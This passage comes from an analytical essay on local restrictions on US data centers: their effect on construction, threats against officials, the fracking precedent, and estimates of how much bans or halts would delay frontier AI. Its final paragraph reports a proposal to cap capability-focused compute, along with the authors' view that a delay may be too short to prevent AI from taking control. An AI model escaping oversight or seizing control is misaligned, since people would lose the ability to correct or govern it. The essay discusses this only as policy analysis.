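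Miklian found no recorded project in most of these counties, 256 of the 445. Another 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, nine got one later, and the order of events was unclear in the other 33. His inventory probably misses some projects that developers were still keeping secret, but some councils do act first. New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centers from a redevelopment plan before anyone had formally proposed one, Data Center Frontier reported. Such a rule may deter developers, but the projects they decide not to propose are hard to count.

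A project makes a restriction more likely. About 27% of counties with a recorded project adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of counties without one. Restrictions tended to come soon after a project was announced. Where Miklian could date both the announcement and the restriction, 33 counties adopted their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months, and only nine in the following six.

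In an ordinary month, about 0.1% of counties adopt their first restriction. In the six months starting with a data center announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher. The increase then fell to 0.38 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An announcement gives residents a specific project to oppose, often while the developer still needs permits.

These figures show when governments act, but not whether acting early works better. In his introduction, Miklian presents early restrictions as more effective at halting construction than later ones. His main construction test instead compares projects that faced an early restriction with all other projects, including those that faced no restriction.

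### Do restrictions stop construction?

The raw numbers suggest that local restrictions do stop projects. Miklian had a county and an announcement month for 898 projects, 110 of them in counties where some government adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of those 110 projects and 47% of the others.

| Projects | Number | Started | Canceled |
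|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction, opposition recorded beforehand | 71 | 17 (24%) | 14 (20%) |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded beforehand | 39 | 1 (3%) | 10 (26%) |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) |

Most of the gap in construction comes from when the projects were announced. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those projects had ten months at most to break ground. A campus announced in August normally wouldn't be under construction by October, regardless of what the council did.

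Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported power capacity. The gap in construction starts shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.89. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, runs from a 16.75-point decrease to a 1.99-point increase. Restrictions may well have prevented some construction, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

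The cancellations are also hard to interpret. Developers canceled restricted projects more than twice as often as others, but only eight of the 24 cancellations came after the restriction. Ten came before it and six in the same month. For nine of the 24, Miklian had only the date of a report about the cancellation, so the developer may have quit even earlier. A council may restrict data centers after one developer leaves in order to keep out the next.

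Other problems with the data could hide a real effect. Miklian matched projects and rules by county, but cities, towns and townships adopted most of the rules, and those rules don't apply outside their borders. Only 39 of his 175 project-rule pairs involve a county government. Some projects counted as restricted were probably never subject to the restriction, which would make restrictions look weaker than they are.

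The clearest difference was between restricted projects with and without recorded opposition beforehand. After Miklian's adjustments, those without it were 20.16 percentage points less likely to have started than the other 788 projects, while those with it were only 1.35 points less likely. This is the opposite of his prediction that restrictions would matter most where residents had already organized. The difference between the two groups is 18.81 points, with an interval from 6.67 to 31.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

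Residents have more reason to organize against a project that is serious and far along, and developers are more likely to build such a project with or without protest, so this pattern doesn't mean that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something specific to oppose but can also exempt the project from a moratorium on new applications.

The "no recorded opposition" category is also unreliable, since a county in it may have had plenty of opposition. Language models checked a sample of 100 records from one of his sources, a tracker of opposition groups, and found full supporting evidence for the named group in only seven.

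Miklian's estimates don't establish his conclusion that citizens are more likely to succeed where local media are strong and neighboring communities have already won. In 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered a project by the month it entered his records, compared with 40% of counties with fewer outlets. Local news therefore probably helps people find out in time to act. But over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 counties without it.

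The abstract also describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties. The main estimate, for neighbors that share an opposition group, is based on five adoptions, and its interval includes zero. Miklian calls this test inconclusive in his results section and acknowledges most of the other weaknesses, but he states his findings more confidently in the abstract and conclusion.

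### Projects that a moratorium leaves alone

A moratorium often exempts the projects that people are already worried about. In March 2026 the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The pause covered only applications filed after March 3, so an expansion by the data center company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, which rents out AI computing, could continue under the old rules because they were already in permitting. Independence, Missouri, adopted a pause that exempted another Nebius project already under review.

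In Birmingham, residents who wanted time to write better rules got it, but those who wanted to stop the Nebius project failed. The exempt project in Independence is classified as restricted in Miklian's data. Leaving it out raises the adjusted gap to 8.76 points, but the interval still includes zero.

Councils have a legal reason for these exemptions, because changing the rules partway through an application risks a lawsuit. Refusing a project can also lead to one. Related Digital, the developer of the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan, sued the township, which settled, Gizmodo reported. Developers also sued Chatham County, North Carolina, according to Fortune (2026). A township has a small legal budget, while the developer of a $16 billion campus can afford a long court fight.

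Higher levels of government can also hinder local resistance. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused land-use permission for a data center in November. But over the summer, the Trump administration had approved a data center on public land inside the city without giving residents a say, as Hoplamazian (2026) reported in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*.

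But a permit isn't always final. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters replaced the council members who had backed Amazon's data center, and a court later ruled the project's permit illegal, according to Gutierrez.

### The threat to build elsewhere

Companies usually bargain with local governments by threatening to build somewhere else. This works on officials who want the tax revenue and will offer a subsidy or relax a condition to keep it. Residents who oppose the data center want the developer to leave, so the threat gives the company no leverage over them. They lose nothing they value if it builds elsewhere, and few of them expect to get one of the data center's permanent jobs.

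Officials seem to view data centers more favorably than the residents who come to meetings. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states. They found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers, then used a language model to label about 10,000 passages by topic, speaker and tone. Data centers came up in nearly 10% of meetings in the spring of 2026, up from less than 1% in early 2023.

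Favorable comments led critical ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials discussed data centers, but critical comments led by about 60 points where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking. Speakers were most positive about jobs and economic development and most negative about air quality and noise.

The comparison is between different meetings, although Rauh and colleagues describe the result as a difference between residents and officials discussing the same proposals. A controversial project attracts more public speakers, and officials may be more critical of it too. People who attend zoning hearings also aren't typical residents, although the polls suggest most of their neighbors agree with them.

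A developer's threat to leave is much stronger when it can build just across a boundary. Residents may then live with much the same noise and pollution, while their own government loses the tax revenue and any say over the project's conditions. Beale made this kind of threat when it warned that it would build near Tucson with or without the city. AI Now Institute cites xAI's move from Memphis into Mississippi as another case of a developer avoiding opposition, but xAI kept its Memphis data centers running, so the move was more an expansion than a relocation.

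It is hard to tell how often refused projects reappear. Miklian's data don't separate abandoned projects from relocated ones. Gutierrez counts the project that Tract withdrew near Phoenix but not the similar one the company later announced nearby.

A developer that moves to another community may face opposition there too. The board in Peculiar, Missouri, approved a rezoning for Diode Ventures 6–0 in April 2024, then removed data centers from the city's zoning code six months later. In July 2026, the company canceled another project, in Henderson County, Texas, after a local backlash. It blamed Governor Abbott's tougher stance on rural data centers, Huff (2026) reported in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*.

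Other developers try again in the same town. The company behind the San Marcos project lost a council vote in August 2025, came back with stricter promises on water, and lost again in February 2026.

The industry can also lose a site permanently. In October 2026 Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia, and the land is now slated for housing and other development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon can look for land elsewhere, but it will have to start the approvals again.

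### Threats and violence

Most opposition is peaceful, but some local officials have faced threats or violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data center in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers", according to Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads*. In May Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, resigned because of death threats that followed the settlement with Related Digital. An Indiana councilwoman said that while she was at a data center meeting, her family was "swatted", meaning that a false emergency call sent police to them (Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly*).

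Voting against data centers doesn't protect officials from threats. The city council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on August 3, 2026, and within ten days police warned members of a credible death threat. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reported that nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed the project. That same month, the council in Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people, postponed a vote on a moratorium because of threats, then rejected it 3–2 a week later.

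Some of the most alarming incidents have a weaker connection to local disputes. A grand jury indicted a man over a June explosion at an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a data center, but *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) gives no motive. The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April had written about human extinction. Prosecutors say data centers' water use was one of several grievances behind a foiled plot to attack a June fighting event at the White House.

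The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, followed posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. Its report, *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the posts opposing data centers. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and far fewer were against individuals. The center warned that the situation could get worse.

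Threats did not stop construction in Saline or win a moratorium in Salix. They may even weaken the opposition, because some councils have responded by shutting down public comment, and public hearings are where residents have the most influence. Police have also arrested residents at meetings, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

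Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, expects local officials to remain targets. Technology executives have bodyguards, while a council member's home address is usually public.

### New York's fracking bans

Local bans have grown into state policy before. Around 2010, towns in New York began using zoning to ban fracking, which extracts gas by pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock. Miklian cites a study by Fedor Dokshin, who found that residents were more likely to win a ban where they worried about nearby drilling and few local landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. Data centers often put residents in a similar position, since one landowner sells the site and many neighbors live beside it.

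Gas companies and landowners challenged the bans, but New York's highest court upheld them in June 2014. By then more than 170 municipalities had adopted bans or moratoria. That December, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban, and legislators wrote it into law in 2020.

The town bans were only part of the reason New York banned fracking. The state had been holding back permits since 2008 while it studied the risks, and Cuomo's officials based the ban mainly on a health review. But the local bans had already put much of the gas off limits, so a statewide ban meant giving up less of it.

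The ban kept large-scale fracking out of New York but did not stop the national boom. US natural gas production rose from about 26 trillion cubic feet in 2014 to about 38 trillion in 2023, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In Pennsylvania, which shares New York's main gas-bearing rock, production rose from about 4 trillion to more than 7 trillion.

Other states overruled their towns. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014, and six months later Governor Abbott signed a law that took away cities' power to ban it.

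Data center developers need large amounts of electricity, but they are freer to move than gas companies, which can drill only where there is gas. Pennsylvania and Texas welcomed the drillers that New York turned away. But opposition to data centers is much more widespread than opposition to fracking was in 2014. In 2026 the governor of Texas paused new data centers, and his successor has promised another pause.

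## How far blocked projects could slow frontier AI

New York's fracking ban barely affected national gas production, and a data center ban in one state would probably do as little to slow frontier AI. Refusing a site slows AI development only if the data center would otherwise have been built and developers fail to replace its capacity elsewhere. The AI company that wanted the capacity must then cut back on developing models as well as on serving customers, and those cuts must outweigh improvements in software. Some of the loss is likely to be offset at each of these stages.

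### How much capacity goes missing

Local restrictions cover a lot of planned capacity but delay little of it. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated that about 20 gigawatts of planned projects were in areas with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts, or 7.5%, faced a delay. Most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or wouldn't need the affected permits until the pause on them had expired. This fits Miklian's finding that restrictions had at most a modest effect on construction starts. Barkin and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such forecasts.

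Opponents are also too late to block most of the data center capacity that will open soon. In the 20 states with the most construction, SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, and builders have already started on about three-quarters of it. For 2028 it expects 62.2 gigawatts nationally, and builders have not yet started on most of it. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of that.

### Where developers go instead

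A developer that loses a site usually has others. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how large companies buy land in several places, withdraw proposals before a vote that other counties could cite, and refile or move to a friendlier jurisdiction. Some choose old industrial sites or land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* calls local control over the technology "largely an illusion" for this reason.

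Moving a blocked project to another site still delays it. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects developers to end up in less advantageous places and to wait longer for electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so a replacement site without power may be of little use to a company that wants to train a model next year.

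Many developers plan to build their own power plants, a trend that Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) links to grid delays. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires gas, air permits and local acceptance. Texas froze environmental permits for data centers from September 21, 2026, until about mid-November, which briefly blocked this option too. In October, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027.

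Developers can avoid local zoning by building on federal land. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for AI data centers in 2025, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the project in Boulder City, Nevada, is also on federal land. But a federal site still needs electricity and may need an air permit from a state agency.

Companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favors technology, warns that state pauses will push investment overseas. That would hurt the American economy but would not slow AI, since a model trained in Abu Dhabi is as capable as one trained in Texas. There is little evidence so far that refusals in American towns have sent projects abroad, probably because it is easier to build in another American town.

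Nobody has measured how much refused capacity developers never replace. The calculation below assumes 20%.

### Training or inference

An AI company that can't get all the capacity it wants has to cut something. Masley expects companies to protect training. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that scarcity would instead make the race to train bigger models too expensive, and that companies would turn to inference because customers pay for it. As evidence that most businesses don't need better models, they note that spending on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

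Masley is probably right about small shortages. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to develop more capable models and 19% to serve customers. If the company had 1% less compute in total, it could protect its research by cutting the compute it uses for customers by about 5%. If it had 30% less, it would have to reduce research even if it cut off every customer.

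The leading companies can also outbid other users for compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings. Anthropic's rental of xAI's computers in Memphis shows how quickly a company with money can get capacity that another company built.

Losing inference capacity could eventually slow training, though, because revenue from customers funds the research. At Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus that opens a year late costs the AI companies using it $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. The customers seem to exist, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. A shortage would also raise the price of capacity already running, so companies with plenty of it might lose little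 or even gain.

### What compute contributes to progress

Models improve because companies use more compute and use it more efficiently. Epoch AI measures efficiency gains by how much less compute a company needs to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year.

Suppose a company also uses four times as much compute for training as it did the year before. The two gains multiply, so the company is as well off as if it had 24 times the compute and last year's methods. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give compute's share of the progress:

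ln 4 ÷ (ln 4 + ln 6) = 0.44, or 44%

If training compute only doubled, its share would be 28%.

The true share may be lower still. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in early December that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. At that speed, the 325,000 chips that Anthropic rents from xAI would take about nine days to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company in that position doesn't need a new campus for each new model. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the figures pointed out that the largest models may be an exception (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's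 Shortform*).

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

A shortage of data centers can also slow software progress by reducing the compute available for research. With 10% less research compute and the same labor, software progress would be nearly 5% slower.

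Algorithmic progress can also depend on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help more in bigger training runs. In his made-up example, a design that activates only part of a model at a time saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company without the compute for the large run would miss most of that gain, even though researchers would count it as algorithmic.

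*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some reason to think this dependence is limited. It estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow such work dramatically. Given these disagreements, it is reasonable to start by assuming that compute drives half of progress and then try other values.

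### A one-year ban in one state

Imagine that an average state bans new data centers for a year. It would have hosted 2% of the country's new capacity, which in 2028 would be about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly less than the Port Washington campus alone. Developers rebuild 80% of that elsewhere, so the country loses 20% of 2%, or 0.4% of the year's additions. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and at a steady pace the industry builds 0.4% of its yearly total in 35 hours. If compute drives half of progress, frontier AI falls 17.5 hours behind:

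8,760 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 17.5 hours

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Illustration | Share of new capacity | Never rebuilt | Compute's share of progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average state | 2% | 20% | 50% | 17.5 hours |
| Developers rebuild nothing | 2% | 100% | 50% | 88 hours |
| Algorithms drive most progress | 2% | 20% | 25% | 9 hours |
| Compute drives nearly all progress | 2% | 20% | 90% | 32 hours |
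| A state like Texas | 30% | 20% | 50% | 11 days |
| Texas, and developers rebuild nothing | 30% | 100% | 50% | 55 days |

The delay depends most on the state's size and the amount rebuilt, because these vary far more than plausible estimates of compute's share. The calculation assumes that companies would cut training and inference equally. If they protected training, as Masley expects, an average state's ban would cause almost no delay.

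If replacements for the rebuilt 80% opened six months late, a ban in the average state would leave progress about 53 hours behind by the end of the year. The delay would fall back to 17.5 hours once the replacements opened, then keep shrinking, because an industry that builds faster each year needs less time to build the missing 0.25 gigawatts.

Masley cites a lower estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who thinks a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers rebuilt none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the other assumptions, but the formula above shows which combinations would fit. If compute drives half of progress, the state would host only 0.1% to 0.2% of new capacity, or roughly 70 to 140 megawatts in 2028, which is one good-sized data center. If the state instead hosted 2%, compute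 could drive only 3% to 6% of progress.

Five to ten hours is therefore a fair estimate for a state where few developers want to build, or for companies that shield training almost completely. It is much too low for Texas, unless nearly all the blocked projects move elsewhere. Barkin and colleagues calculated before the election that Gina Hinojosa's proposed moratorium could keep permits frozen for five to nine months longer than if permitting restarted in December. Under the table's first assumptions for Texas, that would delay frontier AI progress by about five to eight days.

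Several states could also act at once. Nine states that together have about 41% of planned capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause, according to the venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya (*How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?*, 2026). He notes that the pledges cover only new approvals and that most near-term projects are already approved. Forecasts he collected range from about 3 to 15 gigawatts of delayed capacity. If all of that capacity had been due in 2028 and nothing replaced it, the loss would equal 18 to 88 days of building, or 9 to 44 days of AI progress. Most of the loss would be temporary, because delayed data centers still open eventually.

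### Has a refusal hit a frontier campus?

Losing one campus can matter more than its share of national capacity suggests if a company plans to train its next model there. Masley says that, to his knowledge, no block on data centers has affected any of the dozen or so campuses where companies train frontier models. The record mostly supports his claim, since opponents failed to stop the campuses in Saline Township, Port Washington and Memphis.

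A Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, comes closest to being a counterexample to his claim. Stargate is the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would hand over the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to have no power until 2029.

The developer had planned two gas plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. State reviewers found the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, and with the developer about to change its plans, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The pipeline meant to supply that gas had meanwhile been refused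 a route across state land and lacked a required historic preservation approval.

Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the two-year delay to the permit strategy, the pipeline and to organized local opposition, which they say slowed every step. They don't estimate how much each contributed. The pipeline would have had no route even without the opposition, so residents caused only part of the delay.

A narrow version of Masley's claim holds, since no local refusal is known to have permanently stopped a frontier training campus. The New Mexico site was still only a plan, and OpenAI might have used it for inference. But opponents have helped to delay a campus meant for a frontier company, and a delay can leave a campus much smaller than the largest site by the time it opens. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus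 opened. At that rate, a campus that would have set the record if it had opened on time would have about a tenth of the largest site's capacity if it opened two years late.

That would hurt OpenAI more than it would slow frontier AI. OpenAI could train elsewhere, and if it fell behind, Anthropic and Google would keep developing frontier models.

### How many data centers are late because of opposition?

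A widely quoted forecast seems to imply a much larger effect. In early 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would not open on time. It counted at least 16 gigawatts in about 140 projects. Axios reported that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction.

Sightline attributed the delays to local opposition, power constraints and equipment shortages, according to Latitude Media (2026). A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity, which suggests that many would have been late even without local opposition. Sightline's published figures don't show how much of the delay opposition caused. If it caused a third, which is only a guess, opponents would have held up 10% to 17% of the year's capacity, equivalent to about 18 to 30 days of AI progress under the earlier assumptions.

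Even that guess is probably too high. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline counted many speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. One developer had announced a five-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. They also found that Sightline had missed a lot of construction, since two of the largest technology companies alone were building more than the 5 gigawatts it counted as under way. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

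Both firms sell their forecasts, and SemiAnalysis is openly attacking a competitor. Its argument is still the better one here, because delaying a project that existed only in a press release does not reduce the compute that would have been built.

### Lenders and shareholders

Opponents could slow construction more widely if they made investors nervous. Developers borrow much of what they spend, and lenders charge more when a project might lose a permit or open late. According to Palihapitiya, the extra interest investors demand on data center project bonds over government debt rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points in the three months to December 2, 2026. For Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, it rose by 0.15 percentage points.

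For the hypothetical $10 billion Texas campus described earlier, with $8 billion of debt, another 1.18 percentage points of interest would cost $94 million a year. That is less than 4% of the $2.5 billion or more that the campus might earn, so a developer with a reliable tenant could pay it. A smaller developer that hasn't found a tenant might not get the loan. This would leave more construction to the biggest technology companies, which can pay from their own profits or borrow cheaply.

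Politics explains only some of the increase. Technology stocks lost about $3 trillion in early November, which Donald Trump blamed on the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks had been falling for weeks before the election. In mid-October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave then fell 17%.

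One bond is better evidence that investors are worried about the data centers themselves. The extra interest on debt for a Texas data center leased by Amazon rose four times as much as it did on the big technology companies' debt. Investors evidently trust Amazon to pay its bills, so they are more likely to be worried about the project, though a single bond can't show whether they fear Texas politics or construction problems.

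If Gartner is right, local opposition may even help the industry. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash "might save them from themselves" by stopping companies from building data centers they can't fill. Blocking surplus capacity would not slow AI. Epoch AI's finding that demand for tokens is outrunning supply suggests that there was no surplus in the spring of 2026, but there could still be one in 2028.

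### A national halt

A national halt would cause a much longer delay because developers could replace lost capacity only abroad. If Congress stopped all construction for a year and companies replaced a fifth of the lost capacity in other countries, they would be missing 80% of the year's additions, equal to 292 days of building. If compute drives half of progress, the delay would be 146 days, or nearly five months. It would be three months if companies replaced half of the lost capacity abroad, and six months if they replaced none. The ban on chip exports in Bernie Sanders's bill would make replacement abroad difficult, pushing the delay toward six months.

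These estimates may be too low, because a shortage this large would also slow research. If the country's compute would otherwise have doubled during the year, a complete halt would leave companies with half of what they had planned. In Tadepalli's model, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%, and the slowdown would last until companies caught up. If companies divided their compute much like the one in Larsen and Dean's example, they couldn't protect their research by cutting inference.

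The estimates could also be too high. A halt that exempted half-finished buildings would have little effect in its first year, because most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. The Sanders bill does not include this exemption. Companies could also put newer chips into existing buildings if the law allowed it. If chipmakers kept producing during the halt, developers could fill new buildings quickly afterward and recover some of the lost time.

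Limiting how AI companies use their compute could cause a longer delay than stopping construction for a year. Larsen and Dean propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check this. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think even a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. The cap would apply to data centers that are already running, over which zoning boards have little power.
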